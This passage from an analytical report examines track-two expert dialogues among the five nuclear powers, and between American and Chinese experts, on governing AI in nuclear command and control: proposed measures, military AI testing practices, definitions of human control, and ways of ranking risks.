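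The December session went well enough that the convenors devoted the next year to AI in NC3. They held an online meeting on 24 June 2024 and published a summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the following month. The experts thought it would be difficult under current conditions to reach any agreement limiting AI in nuclear systems. The five governments had been unable even to declare jointly that humans would remain responsible for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

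The experts attributed this reluctance partly to confidentiality and competition. Some officials thought the technology too immature to discuss, and some denied that it posed any risk. The Future of Life Institute adds that a government planning to invest heavily in AI may play down the danger to keep public support. It also thinks none of the five governments has a clear internal view of how AI might be used in nuclear command. That would make negotiation difficult, because delegations would have no clear policy to explain. But this could also be the best time to ask for a promise, before any armed service has a programme to defend.

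The experts disagreed about how to approach the subject, and many thought that governments could not discuss AI in NC3 apart from cyber and space security. Yet the convenors wrote that a joint declaration on human responsibility ought to be achievable if the five treated it separately, since each had already made such a statement alone or in a smaller group. Linking the subjects makes technical sense, because an attack on a satellite or cable could corrupt the warning data that AI interprets. But it also risks the diplomatic problem Rand had warned about, in which one state withholds agreement on command systems until it gets its way on something else.

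The most useful point from the June meeting was that staff could use AI to compile the information in a leader's briefing even if all five governments kept it out of the launch decision. Shanahan later raised much the same danger. The declaration the experts had proposed six months earlier would not prevent such use unless it also covered the briefing. The convenors cited unnamed research that younger people could be overconfident in AI and lack the reasoning skills to challenge it. There is no obvious reason to single out the young, and the Future of Life Institute later made the more defensible claim that users in general can trust such systems too much.

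Many of the experts considered faster decisions the main danger. The Future of Life Institute describes both a benefit and a risk of speed. If AI analyses a warning sooner than a human analyst could, the leader has more time to think. But if both sides optimise for speed, neither gains an advantage, and both may end up leaving more decisions to machines. That risk applies only to some uses of AI. Quicker analysis of warnings can help both sides at once, because the defender's software does not change a missile's flight time. The race begins when a state uses AI to find targets and strike sooner, because its rival then has less time to react.

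The experts were also concerned about AI in surveillance. A state that thinks its enemy can find all its nuclear weapons may use them earlier in a crisis. The Future of Life Institute considers this mainly a problem for China, which relies on mobile land-based missiles while the other four depend more on submarines. This seems oversimplified, since Russia also has many mobile land-based missiles. The danger comes from systems outside NC3, so rules on nuclear command would not cover them.

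### Geneva, December 2024

The last roundtable was held on 5 and 6 December 2024. That September, 60 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, had affirmed human control at a summit on military AI in Seoul, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts welcomed both statements. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes the participants as political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists from all five countries, and reports that they discussed how to put the Biden-Xi agreement into practice.

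The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) is the convenors' summary and contains their fullest list of findings. The experts thought that a human should always make decisions about nuclear use and that no state should automate a launch. They thought someone still had to define what the human contributes, so that the person's judgement remains meaningful. They wanted training for the people who use AI as well as for the software. They also thought AI could help outside NC3 by detecting secret nuclear tests, a problem the Pugwash scientists had worked on in 1962.

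The summary's most specific finding is that militaries should not use neural networks at all, especially not in nuclear systems, but could use rule-based AI to support decisions as long as people also have other sources of information to compare it with.

The convenors' example of rule-based software is a route planner. Programmers give it a map with a travel time for each stretch of road and write a procedure for finding the quickest route. If it sends a driver down a closed road, an engineer can retrace the steps and find the error in the map. A neural network instead passes an input, such as a satellite image, through a very large set of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs fit a collection of examples. It might report a missile launch with 94 per cent confidence, but an engineer who inspected the weights would usually not find a reason that a commander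 could use.

The convenors object that neural networks are unpredictable, non-deterministic and unsafe for warfare. "Non-deterministic" is imprecise, because a trained network can be set up to always give the same answer to the same input. Chatbots vary their answers largely because their designers add some randomness. Unpredictability is a better argument. A network can give a confident wrong answer to an input unlike anything in its training. A nuclear crisis would probably produce some unusual inputs, and testers cannot try every input in advance.

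Rule-based software is easier to inspect, but it can still be wrong because it handles only the cases its programmers thought of. The convenors therefore wanted a second source of information to check it against. The Soviet Perimeter system, as Blair described it, followed fixed rules and used no neural network. The preference for rule-based AI would therefore not exclude it, though the separate finding against automated launch would.

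### Two versions of the rule

The convenors' published accounts differ on neural networks. The Strategic Foresight Group's account, dated 6 December 2024, permits "probabilistic AI" for detecting threats and supporting decisions if there is another source of input. The policy brief it wrote with the Future of Life Institute, dated 5 February 2025, has almost the same sentence. The joint summary, which followed on 7 February, bars neural networks.

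Probabilistic AI gives its answer as a likelihood. This includes some older statistical software and most neural networks that classify images. If a warning centre used a neural network to examine satellite data and compared the result with a conventional analysis of radar data, it would comply with the brief but violate the summary.

The Strategic Foresight Group put its name to both versions within three days, so the difference between them cannot be a simple change of mind. Most likely the experts disagreed and each text reflects a different part of their discussion. In the joint summary, the convenors acknowledged that participants had expressed several conflicting views, a warning they had not given in the summaries of December 2023 or June 2024. Although the funder's executive director writes in the preface that "the AI finger should be nowhere near the nuclear button", the funder signed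 the looser version, which is evidence that it did not push the experts towards a ban.

The two versions would differ less if governments took seriously another of the brief's principles, that human operators must be able to understand how an algorithm reached its result. Most neural networks would be hard to explain to that standard, so the requirement could exclude many of them without naming them. This leaves open whether a state could keep neural networks out of its nuclear systems by either route.

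Both versions are much more specific than the 2022 position. The advice from Caen concerned important nuclear decisions and did not distinguish between kinds of AI. In July 2023 the convenors proposed that a human should manage AI in NC3, which assumed that NC3 would include AI. In June 2024 the experts turned to AI that reaches leaders indirectly, and by December they were sorting types of software and attaching conditions to them. The newer approach is more practical because an official can apply it to a particular piece of equipment. The joint summary is also much stricter on neural networks than the advice from Caen, since it would bar them from all military systems, whatever their task.

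The reasons for the change are harder to establish. Russians had joined, the group had more technical expertise, and governments had begun to make their own statements, any of which could have changed the discussion. The summaries do not attribute positions to participants or countries, so they do not show whether the Chinese or Russian experts supported the bar on neural networks. The convenors presented each summary as their best effort to capture the discussion, not as a consensus document. The findings are therefore good evidence of what people from the five countries were willing to discuss, but much weaker evidence of what they agreed on.

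### The proposed measures

In the joint summary, the convenors divided the proposals into national, international and political measures. The national measures, which each government could carry out alone, include fail-safe reviews, regular audits of AI in NC3, an ethics committee and a centre of excellence in each country, and stronger protection against hacking, jamming (blocking a signal) and spoofing (imitating one). Because governments would act alone, these measures do not require trust between rivals, but they also do little to reassure a rival, who cannot see whether an audit took place or what it found.

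The Future of Life Institute goes further on equipment, proposing an "air gap", meaning no network connection, between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. Neither a faulty warning program nor a hacker who had broken into it could then send a launch order. But a person would still relay the program's conclusion, and might believe it even if it were wrong. The institute recognises this, and warns of misjudgement when there is very little time between the warning and the decision. It also suggests research into backup algorithms trained on different data to do the same job, so that one bad dataset would be less likely to mislead them all.

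Internationally, the experts first proposed that the five governments add terms for AI in NC3 to their existing joint glossary of nuclear terms, since Chinese and American experts do not mean quite the same thing by NC3. They also proposed joint training for developers and shared standards for testing AI in nuclear systems. Finally, they wanted the five governments to write guidelines against AI that could automatically start a pre-emptive strike because it predicted an enemy attack.

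A crisis channel for AI failures is the most concrete of the international proposals. If a country's software malfunctioned and its forces began to behave strangely, its officers could tell the other side what had happened. They could also use the channel to ask about a warning they doubted. But a government preparing a real attack would have every reason to send the same reassuring message. The channel would help most if the two sides had already used it for minor faults and found each other truthful.

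On the political side, the convenors asked the five governments to publish and discuss their nuclear doctrines, including AI's role in them. They also proposed regular meetings of senior officers and diplomats, a new expert group on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) attached to the official P5 Process, and better education about AI for officials and the public.

The joint declaration on human control, the main proposal of 2023, is missing from this list. Perhaps the statements from Seoul and from Biden and Xi had made it seem less urgent, although no statement yet covered all five countries. The Future of Life Institute kept the idea and extended it to decision support and communication systems, which would close the gap that the experts had found in June. It said that officials in the P5 Process could work through the subject before a declaration, or the five leaders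 could issue a short one first and have their officials fill in the details.

The brief also proposes an intergovernmental agency to recommend standards for AI in NC3, the most ambitious idea to come out of the initiative. The brief anticipates resistance and suggests that the agency could begin with only joint training.

### Why transparency seemed impractical

The organisers also differed over transparency. In the joint summary the convenors call it critical. The Strategic Foresight Group's own account describes it as ideal but difficult to implement, because the robust verification it would need does not look practical in the short term. The brief with the Future of Life Institute suggests that demanding any form of transparency may be "utopian".

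One reason is secrecy, since the five countries are commercial and technological rivals, and sometimes adversaries in a crisis. Knowing how a warning algorithm works would help an enemy deceive it, much as Blair's description of Perimeter's sensors might have helped a saboteur. The experts at the June meeting thought that knowing how other countries built their systems would reduce tension, but that governments had little incentive to share this information while tension was high.

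Verification is the other obstacle. An inspector can count missiles and visit the factories that make them, but algorithms are invisible, as the Future of Life Institute points out. A government could show an inspector one program and run another, or replace the approved version the next day. The June participants suggested research into privacy-enhancing technology, which lets people share or analyse data without revealing all of it. That might eventually help with test results, but it could not by itself prove which program a command centre was running.

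The brief recommends promoting explainability first and leaving transparency for the distant future. Explainability means that a state's own operators can understand its machines, so a government can pursue it without telling its rivals anything. It makes mistakes less likely but gives other countries no evidence that the risk has fallen.

The convenors' milder request, that governments discuss doctrine, falls in between. A government could say, without disclosing any code, which tasks it gives to AI and who has to confirm the results. Others would have to trust that statement, but the government's own officials could cite the public commitment when a contractor or a commander proposes to exceed it.

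### After 2024

The Future of Life Institute called the December 2024 meeting the "concluding roundtable", and there is no sign of another five-power meeting since. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Conference Reports* lists no five-power meeting after the online one in June 2024, but it also omits the December roundtable, so the list is incomplete.

Both convenors have since worked on related subjects elsewhere. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Antalya and Shanghai Forums* (2025) reports that Waslekar spoke about the possible misuse of AI in nuclear weapons at a diplomatic forum in Turkey. In December 2025 the Geneva centre organised a track-two meeting in Vienna, another neutral venue, for American and Chinese experts only. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), they discussed how the two countries might cooperate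 on AI and nuclear energy, a much easier subject than nuclear command.

The Strategic Foresight Group returned to Caen in April 2026 for the region's peace forum. Its *Normandy Forum for Peace* (2026) describes a class on AI for students from the French foreign ministry's diplomatic school, who also discussed a draft Normandy charter on using AI for peace. The draft calls for human control of AI and a ban on high-risk uses. The region planned to issue the charter after hearing from the students and others.

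## The military AI code of conduct and testing rules drafted by American, Chinese and other experts

In December 2024, the month of the last five-power roundtable, another group of experts completed 22 recommended practices for testing military AI. This group expected militaries to use neural networks, including large language models, and concentrated on how to test them, whereas the roundtable's joint summary would bar them from all military systems. An earlier unofficial, voluntary code of conduct had also covered military AI. The code and the testing practices mainly concern weapons and military systems in general, so they apply to nuclear command partly by extension.

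### Who convened the meetings

The code of conduct came before the testing rules. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, consulted Chinese, American and other experts for two years, in person and online, according to its *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The experts were academics and former officials, some with backgrounds in intelligence or weapons design.

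It is less clear who convened the experts who drafted the testing practices. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credits American, Indian, European and Chinese experts who had met in a track-two dialogue for nearly two years. It does not name a convenor, but it refers readers to an organisation called INHR for the full paper. INHR has run a dialogue of its own since 2018, according to *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), its flyer for an event at the United Nations in Geneva. The speakers at the event, all of whom had taken part in that dialogue, came from China, Russia, India, the United States and Europe.

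The May 2024 meeting in Thailand links the code of conduct to the testing practices. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes it as part of a series in which AI first came up around 2018. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They then turned to testing, and the Americans went to Thailand intending to finalise the proposed standards. The testing practices appeared seven months later.

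This was probably one continuing series, in which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue convened the work on the code and INHR convened the work on the testing practices. The centre and CNAS describe the goals and the delegations in nearly the same words, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DefenseScoop does not name the convenor in Thailand. The centre was also active elsewhere by then. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, records four dialogues that CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue hosted together in 2024 and 2025.

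The only identified meeting place for either text is Thailand, a third country, though a US treaty ally. DefenseScoop's interviews include a claim that such talks helped put AI on the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit, and an admission that someone at every meeting is probably gathering intelligence.

### The code of conduct

The code's organisers wanted to know whether experts from the countries with the most advanced military AI could agree on any principles and limits. The code was to cover weapons with significant AI components and "related military systems", a phrase broad enough to include software that advises a commander.

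Some of the experts had attended the long-running UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where delegates defend their governments' public positions. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue hoped that a discreet process would free the experts from those positions. It also wanted to find limits before AI became too common in armed forces for limits to be practical. However, rules written this early can only be general, because their drafters have not yet seen how the systems fail.

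A separate announcement, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, reports that the experts thought restrictions like those in the code could make the systems safer and make accidental use, intentional use and escalation less likely. The claim about accidents is easier to accept, because a military has its own reasons to want weapons that work as intended, so it might follow a voluntary safety rule even if it doubted that its rival would. A voluntary code is much less likely to restrain a government that has decided to attack.

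Chinese experts could not commit their government to the code, but their help in writing it gave it some value that official texts lacked. China declined to sign an American-written declaration on using military AI responsibly, although over 50 other countries had backed it by mid-2024, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

### The dead pilot

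A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles. The Americans wanted to discuss particular cases, and used simulations to show that principles alone would not help a military in a real incident.

In one tabletop exercise about two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. An algorithm went wrong, and the country that owns the weapon has to convince the other that it did not intend the strike. The participants quickly recognised that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the American-Chinese one.

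The disbelief is reasonable. A government that had killed the pilot on purpose would also blame the algorithm, so the excuse is almost no evidence of an accident. A record made before the incident, showing how the military had tested the weapon and what faults it had found, would be better evidence. If the rival already knew the testing standard, it could check whether the explanation fitted. The former official similarly concluded that a military can't prove an accident unless it has already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

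The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". This is an American's account of a Chinese reaction, and the Americans had chosen the scenarios to make this point. But Chinese experts later helped write detailed testing practices, which supports the claim that the discussion moved away from principles. China-US Focus also described simulated conflicts as an especially valuable part of such exchanges.

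### Definitions and error rates

Shanahan recalled that the two sides had misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons and did not see how their definitions differed until both wrote them down. Even ordinary words caused trouble, since the Americans might write "system" where the Chinese text had a word that translates as "platform".

Such differences can make an agreement meaningless. Suppose one country counts a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can stop it after launch, while the other counts any weapon that selects its own target. If both promised not to use autonomous weapons, the first could still deploy a drone that selects its own targets, as long as someone could stop it after launch. Governments in the official talks still have no agreed definition, though China and the United States both insisted on keeping the word "lethal" when most states wanted to delete it, according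 to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The former official remembered a discussion of acceptable error rates as contentious. According to the official, a Chinese participant said something like "we need a 75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, the participant asked what harm that would do, and suggested one dead American. The official thought this might have been a joke.

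The figure is also meaningless without a unit. A 25 per cent risk per mission would mean about 250 accidents in 1,000 missions, while the same risk over a fleet's whole service life would mean a 75 per cent chance of no accident. An acceptable rate also depends on the consequences, because a false report of a nuclear attack could do far more harm than a misdirected supply drone. The finished practices contain no numerical error rate, perhaps because the group could not agree on one.

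### What the 22 practices require

The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), recommends ten practices for design and development, five for deployment, and seven for standards, incidents and confidence-building.

The experts wanted militaries to keep testing a system until it is retired. Conventional software stays the same until a programmer changes it, but CNAS points out that AI systems may be updated frequently or keep learning while in use. A military should therefore test a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and test it again before using it in a different environment.

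The experts wanted test data to come from conditions as close as possible to real operations. They accepted that such data might be scarce, partly because an enemy will try to prevent its collection, and allowed militaries to add artificial (synthetic) data. They wanted testers to keep track of where all the data came from. Test plans should also specify when testers may use simulation and how they will check that it is realistic.

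Testers should also check whether operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions, so that commanders remain responsible for targeting decisions. This applies to critical decision support systems as well as weapons. It is more demanding than a promise to keep a human in the loop, since that person could approve all of the system's recommendations.

The experts wanted tests of language models to address the models' known limitations and the methods used to adapt them, such as further training on specialised material. Errors in critical decision support and weapon control should stay within "negligible limits". Testers must specify these limits, and each military would decide what counts as negligible.

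After deployment, testers should examine the whole system and the connections between its parts, because components that work separately may fail when combined. They should identify possible catastrophic errors and use "red teams", groups that attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Systems that keep learning while in use need special care, since they may drift into an untested state or learn from data supplied by an attacker.

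### Withdrawal and investigation

If a system stops meeting its performance goals, the military should take "appropriate corrective actions", which could mean retraining it, restricting it or taking it out of service. The rules set no failure rate at which a system must be withdrawn. Tests should cover fail-safe modes and rollback to an earlier version. The experts also endorsed the precautionary principle, which they explained as "caution, pause, and review" when the effects of a new product are unknown or in dispute.

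The flexibility makes sense for a list that covers everything from logistics software to missiles, but it does little to help a rival who wants to know whether a faulty weapon is still in service. The former official hoped for an assurance that a country would not return a weapon to the field until it had found and fixed the fault. The practices do not include that commitment, though they offer a basis for negotiating one.

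The practice on accidents asks governments and international agencies to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. Those standards could settle:

- how serious an incident must be to require an investigation, and whether the investigation may extend beyond the country's own jurisdiction;
- how investigators get access to classified information, and what they publish or protect;
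- how the military corrects the fault;
- how much it discloses about the incident and the correction.

The former official thought the threshold might be a death or the loss of a major asset, anything from a tank to a ship. Deciding who investigates is harder. The official doubted that China would admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and thought neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into its military.

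In the fictional case, the country whose weapon killed the pilot would probably investigate itself. It could follow an agreed procedure, compare the weapon's behaviour with its test records, and show the other side some of the results. A dishonest government could falsify all of this, but fabricating a consistent set of records is harder than blaming an algorithm. Publishing the testing rules in advance would make such deception harder still, and another of the practices encourages governments to release their testing criteria where security permits.

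### How far the texts reach nuclear command

None of the 22 practices contains the word "nuclear". The closest provision is that testers should identify catastrophic errors, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems". Military writers often use "strategic" for nuclear forces, so the phrase probably covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but it could also mean high-level command of any kind. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue does not mention nuclear weapons in either of its accounts of the code.

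The omission may have made agreement easier, because Chinese and American experts could discuss testing without bringing up their countries' most secret systems. Shanahan named AI in nuclear command as one reason for holding such talks, but the group planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

Official texts go further in this respect. SIPRI (2025) identifies a few government initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear weapons and related systems, including the action plan from the September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. That plan, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), also covers military AI generally. But governments adopted it, whereas the 22 practices have only their drafters' support. SIPRI too had to look at general military AI initiatives to find further measures for nuclear forces.

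In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, proposes a code written specifically for NC3. It has 15 rules for all states to consider, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. Crawford models the code on the Hague Code of Conduct against missile proliferation. Its purpose is to prevent any wrongful launch, intentional or accidental, which is much broader than making sure that an AI component works.

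### Testing an early-warning tool

The practices are most useful for NC3 where they apply to a particular piece of software. An example would be a neural network that labels each heat signal detected by warning satellites as a missile, a space rocket or something harmless, such as a forest fire, and puts the most worrying signals at the top of an analyst's screen. The network would have no connection to any weapon.

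Much of the list is easy to apply here. Testers can use recordings of missile tests and space launches, record where they came from, and repeat the tests whenever engineers update the network or add a satellite. Testing the whole warning system might reveal that the same flawed model also interprets the radar data, which would undermine the two-sensor rule. A red team could try to fool the network with decoy heat sources. Engineers could also prevent the network from learning while in service, since a rival might otherwise use harmless launches to mistrain it.

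The practice on human supervision may be the most valuable for nuclear command and control. In drills, testers could show analysts a false warning and measure how often they reject it in the minutes available. This would test for automation bias, although analysts who suspect a drill may be calmer than they would be in a crisis.

Measuring the false-alarm rate is possible but slow. By a standard rule of thumb, if a system runs for *n* independent days without a false alarm, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per day. To show that the tool raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, they would need about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. Archived data can shorten the wait, provided the developers did not train the tool on it, but most of it comes from peacetime.

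Even that rate would not tell a leader how far to trust an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, that the tool detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same tool is about 91 per cent likely to be real. Most of that difference comes from a political judgement about the enemy, which no software test can supply. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, when unusual military activity might well confuse the network.

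The practices fail more completely on missed attacks, because testers have no real examples of a large missile strike. If they simulated 300 attacks and the tool caught every one, the same rule of thumb would put its miss rate below 1 per cent. But that figure would apply only to attacks like the simulated ones, and an enemy has good reason to try something the designers did not think of. Testers can check a simulation of one missile against a real test launch, but they have no comparable test for hundreds of missiles arriving amid jamming and decoys.

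This makes several practices unworkable. Testers cannot reproduce the real operating conditions or fully validate the simulation. After deployment, they can monitor whether the tool meets its goal for false alarms but not whether it would detect an attack. They could specify a negligible miss rate but not show that the tool achieved it.

Test material is also scarce for ordinary military AI. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that defence accounts for only about 2 per cent of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Funding could fix much of that shortage, for example by paying for drone trials, but it cannot produce data on real nuclear attacks.

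A military could avoid part of the problem by letting the tool add signals to an analyst's list but never remove any. Existing methods of detecting an attack would stay in place, and the main new risk would be false alarms, which testers can measure. The protection is incomplete, because analysts might search less carefully when the tool finds nothing.

A warning tool is also harder to withdraw than a weapon. A military can ground a drone it doubts, but switching off a warning tool may leave its users less able to detect an attack. Withdrawing the tool therefore requires an older system that still works and analysts who still know how to use it.

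Finally, a false warning that killed nobody and destroyed nothing would fall below the threshold the former official suggested for an investigation. Governments could lower the threshold to include near misses. An investigation might then prevent the next false warning, but it would finish far too late to help in the crisis that prompted it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Test records could help in those minutes only if the other government had already seen them.

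## The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The experts who gave that warning were Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a track-two dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The dialogue began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

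Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is only one of the dialogue's subjects. The October 2024 sessions in Venice covered disinformation and the risks of advanced AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Dubai a year later, the experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons, but Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives more space to ranking AI risks in general.

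### The participants and their methods

At a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about starting the dialogue. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the first three rounds. They kept the discussions confidential until Fu and Allen (2020) published paired essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, later headed the American delegation.

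The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, a specialist in military law and an engineer who studies how people work with computers. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) also lists "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how close the team is to the Chinese government. The meetings have also grown large for confidential conversations. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended the February 2026 round.

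Several participants explained their methods in a public webinar, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought the most useful early step was an exchange of memos on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures, they may expect China to deploy AI without safeguards and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. The memos weakened this reasoning, at least among the people who read them.

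The group also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. One of the first scenarios involved AI and nuclear use. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for the subject and found that it was. The two sides sometimes took turns writing scenarios, and each could learn what the other feared most by seeing which accidents it chose.

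### How neutral the venues were

The first round of the dialogue took place in Beijing, the second in Munich, and the third online because of the pandemic, so Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* is only partly accurate in describing regular meetings "in neutral countries". Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of “US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) places the eighth in Milan. Four rounds took place in Munich, two in Italy, one in Dubai and one in Bali. The Bali round received money from the Minderoo Foundation of Australia, as Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges.

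These meetings were held in third countries, but Germany and Italy are American allies in NATO. One convenor is American and the other Chinese, so neither is neutral either. The dialogue may have returned to Munich mostly for convenience. All four rounds there took place in February, when the city hosts a large annual security conference, and Kahl described one as a meeting on its sidelines.

The better argument for meeting in third countries is that researchers can attend more easily. In September 2026 Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, called online platforms and meetings in third countries essential, because researchers worry that taking part could make their future travel or academic exchanges more difficult. A meeting in Munich spares a Chinese scientist an American visa application and an American scientist a trip to Beijing, but it does not hide their attendance. The two teams were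 able to begin in Beijing, without neutral ground, but that was in 2019, when travel was easier.

### Two glossaries

The participants soon found that they needed to define their terms. At first they planned to publish a joint glossary, and in September 2023 the two teams had 25 overlapping entries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). The P5 governments had set a precedent by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, although Xiao pointed out that it had taken them ten years.

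By the following spring, the teams had decided to compare their definitions rather than merge them. Brookings explained that the teams did not want to settle for the lowest common denominator. Many of the definitions also came from government documents, which scholars cannot change. A compromise might have matched neither country's policy and so been of little use to officials.

Brookings (2024) published the American list in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The additions include "loss of control", "unintentional escalation" and "strategic stability", so the glossary expanded from weapons to include crises. The Chinese team published its own lists in parallel. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) explains that, for the second list, each side defined nine of the 20 terms the two sides had proposed.

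"Meaningful human control" shows why the comparison was worthwhile. The American experts require three things:

- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful;
- designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have the training to control it.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that a human confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as during target verification and before a strike, so that the military does not rely exclusively on sensors or software.

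Suppose a drone operator sees a blurred image and is prompted to confirm first the target and then the strike. The operator confirms both without being able to tell what the image shows. This probably satisfies the Chinese definition, because a person confirmed each critical step, but it fails the American one, because the person did not know enough. If the two governments promised each other meaningful human control, one could keep the promise in a way that the other considered a violation.

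The same gap matters for nuclear weapons. A president who orders a launch after a misleading briefing has confirmed the decision, but has not made an informed one. The Chinese definition offers some protection here too, because it rules out relying on sensors alone. But both teams wrote their definitions for weapons, and neither definition clearly covers the warning and briefing systems that shape what a leader believes.

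### Four phases of a crisis

Discussions of military AI tend to be either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to be useful, Sisson complains in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Sisson's remedy is a simple model of an AI-powered military crisis between two states. It has four phases:

1. **Initiation.** An AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.
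2. **Action.** The other state observes what the system does.
3. **Effect.** The action kills people or damages infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. **Response.** The harmed state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates.

The response can start the cycle again, particularly if it also uses AI.

Sisson divides technical failures into errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and natural distortion of a signal. Government uses can disrupt or destroy a system, and they can be intentional or else accidental or unauthorised. These categories call for different remedies, since better testing may catch a programming error but will not stop an officer who acts without orders.

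The model also separates governance, which is meant to prevent crises, from preparedness, which is meant to limit the harm once one has begun. Governments tend to discuss promises and prohibitions, which are part of governance. A state that assumes some failures will happen anyway also needs a plan for the first few minutes after one occurs.

### Why the risks are hard to rank

Two governments cannot address every possible failure at once, so Sisson considers three ways of deciding which to address first. The most familiar is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness. Seriousness is easier to judge. In the American glossary, for example, an event is catastrophic if it permanently harms at least 20 per cent of a country's population. But Sisson points out that there is no accepted method for estimating the probability of an AI-powered crisis.

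An invented example shows how much this matters. Imagine that faulty drones kill about 100 people a year, and that a false missile warning could start a war that kills 100 million. One analyst puts the chance of that war at one in 10,000 per year, and another at one in ten million. The expected deaths per year are

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000, or

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10.

The false warning is 100 times worse than the drones by the first estimate and a tenth as bad by the second. Experience cannot settle the argument, because ten years without such a war would show only that the annual rate is probably below 30 per cent, by the rule of thumb for testing a warning tool, and both analysts already believed that. Each government could also choose the estimate that justified restricting the other's favourite systems.

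Multiplication is still useful in some cases. If two failures seem about equally likely, the more serious one should come first, even if nobody knows the probability. A cheap precaution may also be worth taking at any plausible estimate. In the example, halving the risk of war would save an expected five lives a year even by the more optimistic analyst's estimate.

Sisson's second method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. This avoids probabilities, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the scenarios. A list might have ten entries for ways a drone can misidentify a target and only one for a false missile warning, but these counts don't measure relative danger. Sisson also accepts that some scenarios are impossible to foresee.

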